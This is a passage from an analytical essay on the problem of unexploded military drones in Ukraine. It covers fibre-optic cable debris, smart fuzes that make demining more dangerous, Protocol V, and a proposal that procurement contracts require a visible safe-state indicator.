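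That supports his prediction about remnants but complicates his legal argument, which assumes well-equipped drones. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the signal and makes them largely immune to jamming. The operator may still be able to record where such a drone went, but loses contact if the cable breaks. Quality also varies. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a commander whose vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Soldiers in that position will care more about getting working drones than about whether the drones can diagnose their own faults.

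According to Counter-IED Report's *Ukraine*, millions of kilometres of thin cable litter the land, creating a new challenge for demining teams. Protocol V would not require anyone to remove the cable itself, since it contains no explosive.

Smart components can also make clearance more dangerous. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, describe devices that go off after a programmed delay, or in response to proximity, magnetism or disturbance. Deminers used to check that a suspect device was safe by moving it from a distance, but that test is no longer reliable. They may now have to partly dismantle a device to confirm its state, which can set it off. The paper's examples are mainly mines, and a sensor that records a drone's position does not have to trigger its warhead. But a deminer who finds a damaged drone cannot tell from the outside what kind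 of sensor it has, or whether its self-destruction timer is still running.

Any standard for drones would therefore have to be cheap and make the safe state visible, for instance with an indicator that shows when the fuse has lost power. Ukraine's defence ministry buys enough drones to try this through its contracts, without waiting for talks in Geneva. By April 2026 it had already delivered 92% of the previous year's total of fibre-optic drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). However, Ukrainian contracts would not affect Russian drones, which may be most of those that fall unexploded on Ukrainian land.
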